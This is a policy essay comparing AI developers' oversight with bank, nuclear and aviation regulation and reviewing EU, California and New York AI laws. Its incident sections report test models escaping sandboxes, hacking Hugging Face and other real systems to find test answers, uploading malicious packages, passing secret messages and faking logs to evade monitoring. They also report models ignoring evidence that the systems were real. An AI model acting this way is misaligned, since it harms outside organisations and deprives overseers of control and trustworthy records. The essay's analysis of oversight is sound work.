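A company can usually ignore an outside reviewer's report that a safeguard doesn't work. Regulators in banking, nuclear power and aviation are much harder to ignore, because companies in those industries need a licence and the regulator can restrict or revoke it. AI developers need no licence, and the laws that now apply to them mostly require a company to write down how it manages catastrophic risk, follow that plan, and report certain incidents.

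### Permission to operate

Government examiners work inside America's largest banks all year. They read internal risk reports, question staff, and rate each bank from 1 to 5 on areas such as capital and management. When they find a weakness, they give the bank a deadline to fix it. If the bank doesn't, regulators can order it to raise capital or stop paying dividends, and they can remove executives for serious misconduct. Once a bank's equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to close it.

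Wells Fargo paid $185 million in penalties in 2016 because its staff had opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and risk management. The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year. The cap lasted until June 2025, and it almost certainly cost Wells Fargo far more than the 2016 penalties.

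Supervisory powers only help if examiners use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Fed's own review concluded that its staff had seen many of the problems but had been too slow to force the bank to fix them.

Every American nuclear plant has on-site inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can suspend a plant's licence or order it to shut down. The NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Nobody had been hurt, but the plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC fined the owner of the Davis-Besse plant $5.45 million after acid ate most of the way through the reactor lid. The two-year closure cost the owner about $600 million.

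In aviation, a manufacturer needs one certificate for an aircraft's design and another for its production, and each aircraft needs its own certificate before it can fly. When a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. It then limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month and didn't raise the limit until October 2025.

### Learning from near misses

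In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an air traffic control instruction and flew into a mountain ridge. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it reports. NASA's analysts remove the names and warn the industry about hazards. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA usually doesn't impose a penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.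 NASA has received more than two million reports. Because they are voluntary, they can show that a mistake happens but not how often.

Reporting is mandatory for serious events. An airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident and of listed incidents, such as a fire in flight, a flight control failure, or damage of more than $25,000 to someone else's property. These incidents must be reported even if no one is injured. A nuclear operator must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within eight hours of finding that one of the plant's main safety barriers is seriously degraded. It then has 60 days to send a written report on the cause and the repairs. The NRC normally publishes these reports.

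The NTSB is independent of the FAA, whose own decisions may have contributed to an accident. It can't fine anyone or write rules, and courts can't use its conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages, which makes witnesses less afraid to talk. Its preliminary report usually appears within about a month and covers the facts but not the cause. The final report often takes a year or more.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents, including those on test flights. In 2011 a Gulfstream G650 crashed during a take-off test in New Mexico, killing its crew of four. The NTSB found that the aircraft had rolled unexpectedly on two earlier test flights and that Gulfstream hadn't investigated those events properly.

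### Three laws for AI developers

The European Union has the strictest of the three main laws, and New York's doesn't take effect until next month.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Providers of models trained with over 10^25 operations | Developers of models trained with over 10^26; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Largely as in California |
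| Work inside the company | Framework, risk report on each model, assigned responsibilities, outside evaluation | Framework, report on each new model, whistleblower channel | Framework, disclosures to the state |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Department of Financial Services; attorney general |
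| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable models. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

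Under the safety chapter, every signatory must assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, the company must normally send the AI Office a report explaining why these risks are acceptable. It needs outside evaluators unless it can't find anyone qualified or the model is about as safe as one already assessed. It must also assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, monitoring them and checking the controls. This division resembles a bank's three lines of defence, and the chapter gives a chief risk officer and internal auditors as examples of who might do the monitoring and the checking.

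Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, or restrict or recall a model. This is the closest equivalent to losing a licence that any AI developer faces. But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission has to find and act on problems while people are already using it.

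The California Legislature took a lighter approach in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its models' weights and governs this work. It must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The developer can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full text for five years.

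California's law protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They can report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. If a worker sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company needs "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. The protection is strong but covers a rather narrow group. NASA accepts reports of ordinary mistakes, such as a mechanic fitting the wrong bolt, whereas California's rules cover dangers that could become catastrophes, which excludes most ordinary near misses.

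New York's law follows California's in most respects. The law firm Davis Polk explains that it puts the heaviest duties on large developers, which must publish and follow risk frameworks. Its reporting deadline is shorter than California's, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The deadline also applies when a company reasonably believes that an incident has happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A company therefore can't delay its report by keeping the investigation open.

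The more important difference between New York's and California's frontier AI laws may be who enforces them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad powers for New York's Department of Financial Services to write and enforce rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has long experience of scrutinising companies' risk reports, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters.

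The American fines are tiny relative to a large developer's revenue. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million every 26 minutes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives New York's maximum for repeat violations as $3 million, which is about 80 minutes of revenue. The EU's 3% fine would be $600 million, or 11 days of revenue. Fines for several violations can add up, and companies don't want an attorney general to sue them for misleading the public about safety. Still, neither state can cap an AI developer's growth, as the Fed did to Wells Fargo.

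### What the laws leave to the company

None of the three laws sets a level of acceptable risk. The EU code requires a company to define its own tiers of risk, explain when it would consider a risk acceptable, and choose a safety margin. The Commission could object to a choice it found too lax, but it has no number of its own to compare that choice with, whereas the NRC has one for damage to a reactor core.

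OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the code's four risks. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true, since influence campaigns depend on how people use a model, but this approach leaves OpenAI free to release a model before it has decided how to measure the risk.

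California leaves even more to the developer. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' disclosures. A company has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague, because a developer that promises to stop training at a clear threshold breaks the law if it continues, while one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" would find it hard to break the law.

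Supporters of SB 53 see this freedom as deliberate. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting leaves people exposed. In their view, the law lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government checks their claims. This is a reasonable way to start regulating something new, but the checking is the weak part so far. The attorney general can investigate a suspected violation, but SB 53 doesn't provide for inspectors to visit companies or test their models, so the state depends heavily on what developers and whistleblowers tell it.

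### The break-ins of 2026

The laws had their first serious test in the summer of 2026, when several developers' models entered real companies' systems during security tests.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an automated intruder had carried out more than 17,000 actions in its systems within hours. The company had detected and stopped the attack but did not know who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

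Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic then searched its records of more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In these tests, a partner company's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, but the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access.

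| Models and target | When it happened | How it came to light | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one incident | January | Anthropic's second search | September |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | Anthropic's first search | 30 July |
| OpenAI, a German website | May | Reporting by Reuters | September, by Reuters |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | June and July | Hugging Face's own detection | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |

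Meta also disclosed an incident, and on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported one from its own testing. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Government testers, like companies, can therefore cause incidents, which is one reason aviation keeps its investigators separate from its regulator.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had found the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified the testing partner and tried to notify the three organisations. It initially reached only two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic also told the operators of a public software repository where Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package,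 which then ran on 15 real systems. The post mentions no report to a regulator.

Hugging Face announced the attack first, and OpenAI then came forward. That prompted Anthropic to search its records, which is how the public learned about the Claude incidents. Near-miss reporting is supposed to work this way, with one disclosure prompting the next. But this depended on a victim with good security and on companies that chose to be open. If the first target had been as unobservant as the organisations Anthropic contacted, the January incident might still be unknown.

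### Did anyone have to report?

An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law requires a report on the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model only if someone is killed or injured. It requires a report on other harm only if the harm comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

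A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also be a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED concluded that the condition about tests excluded OpenAI's test. The wording makes that debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to provoke hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which strongly suggests an attempt to evade monitoring. OpenAI could still argue that none of this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. An airline could not make a similar argument about a fire in flight, because in-flight fires are on the list of events it must report.

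New York's 72-hour deadline would make little difference if the state applies California's definition of an incident. The EU code fits better, because it requires a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach that is linked, or reasonably suspected to be linked, to a model. How the code applies to unreleased models is less clear. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

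California's first annual summary of critical incidents is due from 1 January 2027. If the Hugging Face break-in doesn't count as one, the summary may contain very little, and readers could easily take that as good news.

### Who investigated

If an airline's test aircraft left the test range and wrecked someone else's hangar, the airline would have to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately and preserve the flight recorders. The NTSB would decide what to examine and whom to interview, and it would publish its findings. The airline could contribute evidence but couldn't exclude its own management from the investigation.

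OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face attack, but it limited what they could investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and around 700 had joined the attack. Mission Local reports that the investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

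Anthropic agreed to give METR much broader terms for its own incidents: an initial eight weeks, access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews in which staff may share confidential information. These terms are fairly close to those of an NTSB investigation, except that Anthropic chose the investigator and could have decided not to have one.

Anthropic also corrected its first account. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that the real systems were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that its models had disregarded good evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers altered the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only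 when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, and it had released the first account quickly to inform people. But the NTSB avoids the need for such corrections by leaving causes out of its preliminary reports. An AI developer could likewise publish within days what its model did, when, and to whom, and hold back the explanation until someone has tested it.

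The first search had missed some records as well. Anthropic found the January incident in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and then scanned about 481 million more transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged and found no other incident as serious. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught it.

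### What changed

Both companies paused some of their work. Anthropic now has rules for outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Before every test, they must confirm that the environment is sealed. They must tell the model which systems it may attack and have a monitor that can end the run. They should also check that the task can be solved, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it. These rules resemble the procedures that follow an air accident, but they bind only Anthropic and its partners, so a competitor can make the same mistake unless it reads the post and decides to copy the rules.

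California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models, an idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

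He has also signed two related laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law would have required anyone to report the Hugging Face attack.

The recommendations California published on 18 November go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a system in which the state, rather than companies, sets baseline safety standards. Independent testers would check each model during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and would need a verified plan for shutting down their models. The state could cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown.

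The state would still have to turn these proposals into binding rules. The power to order a shutdown would be similar to the NRC's, but the NRC also has on-site inspectors who can tell it when to use that power. Wider incident reporting would be the easiest part to adopt, because the state could simply list unauthorised access to an outside system as a reportable event, even if nobody was hurt and even if the model was taking a test.

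## Whether AI companies should be held to these standards

Governments could make AI developers adopt the controls that banks, airlines and reactor operators use, or developers could adopt them voluntarily. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. AI developers may cause as much harm as companies in those industries.
2. The controls reduce harm where companies use them.
3. The controls can work for AI.
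4. One developer can adopt them without making the world less safe.

The last premise matters mainly for voluntary adoption, because a law would also bind competitors, at least those in the same country.

### How much harm AI could do

A disaster on this scale doesn't require superintelligence. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread worldwide and caused about $10 billion in damage. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could help a well-funded team create weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19's or worse. If a model makes events like these noticeably more likely, its developer belongs in the same category as a reactor operator.

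The best case against this premise is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world about as slowly as electricity did, because businesses and governments need decades to reorganise around a new technology. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes preparations for catastrophic risk as "on track", with work still to do. On this view, society has time to build defences, and many of the best ones lie outside the AI companies, such as email filters that can stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

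*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) recommends resilience and research that reduces uncertainty. It warns that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary, the paper also argues that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of AI risk, because these lack the foundation that actuarial data give to insurance prices.

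The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of these claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning it. Events have also weakened the argument from slow adoption. An attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt a model, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, some before the models had any customers.

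Even a small probability of catastrophe would also be enough to justify these standards. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a one-in-10,000 chance each year that AI enables an attack that kills a million people. That comes to 100 expected deaths a year, not far below the average of about 140 a year from airline accidents in the five years to 2024. A sceptic who won't estimate the probability has no basis for saying that the risk is smaller than aviation's.

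Aviation, banking and nuclear power are normal technologies, and they all have these controls. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor has good reason to oppose forced pauses but should welcome incident reports and outside reviews, which reduce uncertainty.

### Whether the controls reduce harm

Flying has become about 39 times safer since the 1970s. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that one passenger died per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

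Flying also became safer because engines became more reliable, navigation improved, and pilots practised emergencies in better simulators. But technology doesn't explain everything. Airlines around the world buy mostly the same Boeing and Airbus models, yet the risk per boarding was still more than 30 times as high in the countries with the worst records as in those with the best. Some of that gap comes from weaker regulation and oversight, and the rest includes the effects of older aircraft and poorer airports.

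Separating controls from technology and regulation is partly artificial. For example, investigators kept finding that crews had flown working aircraft into hillsides, so in the 1970s the FAA required an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. The alarm is a piece of technology, but investigations showed that it was needed and regulation made it standard.

Medicine offers a cleaner test, because hospitals introduced a single control without changing much else. In 2009 researchers reported that deaths after surgery had fallen from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that adopted a safety checklist. Ontario then told all its hospitals to use such checklists, and a 2014 study of 101 of them found no significant fall in deaths. Nearly all the hospitals said they were using the checklist, but that may only mean that staff ticked the boxes, which is much easier than getting a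 surgical team to stop and talk.

Banking provides the main evidence against the controls. The banks that failed or needed rescuing in 2008 had risk departments, models and supervisors, as did most of those that failed in 2023. But the strength of banks' controls varied. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The finance professors Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored 74 large American banking groups on, for example, whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives and how often the risk committee met. Groups with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it. This doesn't prove that the officers prevented the losses, since a cautious board might both pay its risk officer well and avoid bad mortgages, but it is some evidence that powerful risk officers help.

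Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known criticism of the whole approach in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). He argued that outsiders can't see whether a company is safe, so they ask for evidence that it has a process. The company then produces records for auditors to check. Employees learn that they are more likely to be blamed for a missing form than for a bad judgement, so they put their effort into protecting themselves. The Nimrod safety case and Ontario's checklists both fit this description.

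Power's criticism applies directly to AI, because most of what outsiders can grade is documents. A law that required longer frameworks could easily just make developers better at writing them. The evidence is much stronger for controls that make someone test the real system or give someone the power to stop it than for controls that only produce a report.

### Whether they suit AI

Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for AI risk were written before general-purpose models existed and cover narrow systems. They also warn that some safety practices emerging at frontier developers may undermine established risk management. Critics of applying controls from finance and engineering to AI companies usually make four objections.

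The first objection is that AI catastrophes have no accident record. In 1972, nuclear engineers had only a few meltdowns to learn from, mostly at small or experimental reactors, but they had records for pumps and valves. Nobody has equivalent records for the inside of a neural network. Ziosi and colleagues say that experts' judgements may have to fill the gap, although researchers know little about how well this works for frontier AI. The lack of a record is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities, but a company doesn't need one for many other controls, such as restricting access to a model or protecting a reviewer's pay. Developers can also start building a record from smaller incidents, as airlines did.

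Another objection is that a model's abilities change within months, so an assessment may be out of date before the reviewer finishes it. Other industries match the timing of reviews to the pace of change. A bank recalculates its trading risk every evening, and an aircraft maker needs approval whenever it makes a major design change. Anthropic has a similar rule, which requires it to publish a new analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public. Thirty days is rather long for a model already in use inside the company, but a regulator could shorten the deadline.

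A harder problem is that an AI system may respond to being tested. Banks do this too. Some bought insurance designed to make their stress-test results look better, and supervisors changed the rules in response. But Collman and colleagues note that in mature industries the system under assessment can't subvert the assessment. They add that safeguards covering 99% of the possible lines of attack can succeed only 1% of the time, because a capable opponent will look for the gap. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

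Finance and engineering offer only limited help with AI models that may deliberately behave differently when tested. Developers can rely less on test results and more on measures that work whatever the model's aims, such as narrow permissions and logs that it can't edit. Banks use similar measures, such as not letting a trader confirm his own trades. But these measures don't show whether a very capable model is trustworthy, and no other method borrowed from finance or engineering will either.

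Finally, some harms can't be undone. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from thousands of crashes. Collman and colleagues observe that carmakers mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Society could tolerate that delay because each crash killed only a few people, but it couldn't tolerate learning about engineered pandemics or a loss of control through repeated accidents.

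The possible scale of an AI accident is an argument for stricter standards than the older industries have. The American benchmark for nuclear reactors allows core damage once in 10,000 reactor-years, and even a meltdown harms a limited area. If an AI accident could kill all eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year.

Adding risks together is a less familiar difficulty. Developers usually judge biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control separately. Suppose a model carries four independent risks of catastrophe, each with a yearly chance of one in 10,000, just within its limit. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is then about one in 2,500, which might be more than anyone meant to accept. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks often lack a method for judging the total risk. Aviation solved the same problem by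 dividing an overall target among about 100 failure conditions. AI developers could do a rough version of this even with poor estimates.

### The competition argument

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. It now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It says that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

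Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful AI developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 1% chance. If the careful developer stopped, the total risk would rise only if the careless developer's risk rose above 1.1%, perhaps because it lost access to safety research it would have copied. But if both started at 1%, the remaining developer's risk would have to more than double. The argument that stopping would increase the total risk is therefore strong only for a company that is much safer than its competitors, and a company can't show that it is without estimating its own risk.

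Amodei argues, however, that Anthropic starts a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. But he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". In his view, spreading them does not justify a race to superintelligence.

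### Marginal-risk clauses

Developers put the competition argument into their policies through clauses on marginal risk. GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace how Anthropic's clause grew. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent measures. Since February 2026 it has committed to a lower level of protection by default, and it adds more if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also allow them to respond to what competitors do.

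Clauses that judge a model by its marginal risk have a flaw even when companies apply them honestly. Suppose three companies offer models that would help an attacker equally, and the attacker needs only one. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because the other two would still be available. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though the three together create the danger. A nuclear regulator avoids this problem by setting the same limit for every plant, regardless of what other plants do.

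Anthropic has tried to make its clause harder to abuse. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk when the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare its competitors' safeguards with its own and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It promises to say when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms. Anthropic could still make a dangerous decision under these rules, but it would be harder to hide.

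Campos and colleagues at SaferAI would not allow the exception. Under their proposed scheme, a developer that can't stay within its risk tolerance has to stop, whatever its competitors do. This gives the public a much clearer promise, but a company might well break it if a careless rival were about to overtake it.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to Anthropic's change but ended up fairly positive about it, because they think the collective action problem is real and that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had passed a threshold, because passing one could have forced it to pause.

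The two were still concerned that a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable while defending a release would get much less attention than a pause, which would have been a credible warning and could have moved governments to act. They also worried that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. In their view, Anthropic could have promised to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals regardless of what competitors did. And if only regulation could solve the problem, they wrote, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it.

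Ten months before Anthropic's change, Collman and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already questioned the reasoning behind it. They said Anthropic had never published a numerical estimate comparing the risk it causes with the risk it prevents. They want a developer either to stop or to state explicitly why continuing is worth the risk. The invented example above supports them, because the case for continuing depends on the relative size of those risks. Anthropic has since published far more of its reasoning, but still no such estimate.

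### Proposals for shared rules

If the competition argument is correct, it is a strong reason to bind every company to the same rules. American banks made this argument in the 1980s, when they complained that stricter capital rules would lose them business to Japanese banks, which held much less capital. The United States and Britain agreed on common rules in 1987, and Japan had reason to join because its banks wanted to operate in New York and London. The first Basel accord followed in 1988. It gave every large bank a minimum capital requirement, though competitive pressure continued, as the long delays to Basel's newer trading rules show.

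OpenAI proposed something similar for AI on 30 November 2026. *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the rules to apply to every leading developer because, it says, its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

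OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If p is always one in eight, the perplexity is eight. A better model scores lower. The measure is easy to compute and more precise than phrases like "well-protected systems". But scores are comparable only if companies test on the same text and divide it the same way, and a company could cheat by training on that text. Reinforcement learning might also make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text.

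The proposal is still far from a working limit. It names a quantity to measure, but Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The post says only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products might also violate antitrust law unless governments took part. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supports combining collective action by developers with government measures that change incentives and help with monitoring. In September it also asked for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*.

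Amodei would rely more on law. His position has developed quickly since Williams and Freund criticised Anthropic's lobbying. In June he called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The same month, Anthropic (2026) proposed duties for frontier developers, but said it was more confident about some than others. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up.

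His latest essay, published on the same day as OpenAI's post, names five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

- Companies would assess risk whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
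- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could work on its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Letting officials block a model would make AI regulation much more like nuclear regulation than any current American law does. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. But the principles don't define how much risk is "unacceptable", so lawmakers or a regulator would still have to set the limit. Amodei also wants a federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees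 with him on both points.

The waiting period could make a difference if it is long enough. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, whereas Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days. If a company finished a new frontier model every four months, the legal wait would take up half to three-quarters of that time, and Anthropic's voluntary wait would take up about an eighth. The gap illustrates the competition argument, since Anthropic is willing to accept a much longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too.

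Outsiders have reason to be suspicious when a leading company proposes to slow the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. A general slowdown could protect the leader's position, but the waiting period applies mostly to whoever has the most capable model. In either case, Karpf's objection is a reason for legislators to write the rules. Amodei accepts this, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one defecting company could put the public at risk.

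Legislation may take a long time. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. A national law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei proposes keeping them behind with export controls and better security, which might give American companies enough time to be careful.

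### Controls that the objections don't touch

Developers don't have to wait for Congress to adopt everything. The table shows how far the main objections apply to each control.

| Control | Needs an accident record | New model makes it out of date | A model could undermine it | Could cost a developer its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise probability estimates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stress tests and red-teaming | No | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
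| Stop rules | No | Sometimes | Yes, if they depend on its test results | Yes |
| Published risk tolerance | No | No | No | Only if it leads to a delay |
| Risk officer with protected pay | No | No | No | Only if it leads to a delay |
| Incident reporting | No | No | Only by hiding incidents | No |
| Internal audit | No | No | Hardly | No |

The competition argument applies to long pauses and very expensive security, but not to employing internal auditors who report to the board. Twenty auditors costing $1 million each would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earned $20 billion a year. They could check filters and shutdown systems without delaying any model, so employing them wouldn't let a careless rival overtake the developer. Neither would keeping a log of every breached limit and who approved it. If Power is right, such auditors could still end up checking paperwork, so the board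 should judge them by the faults they find in working systems.

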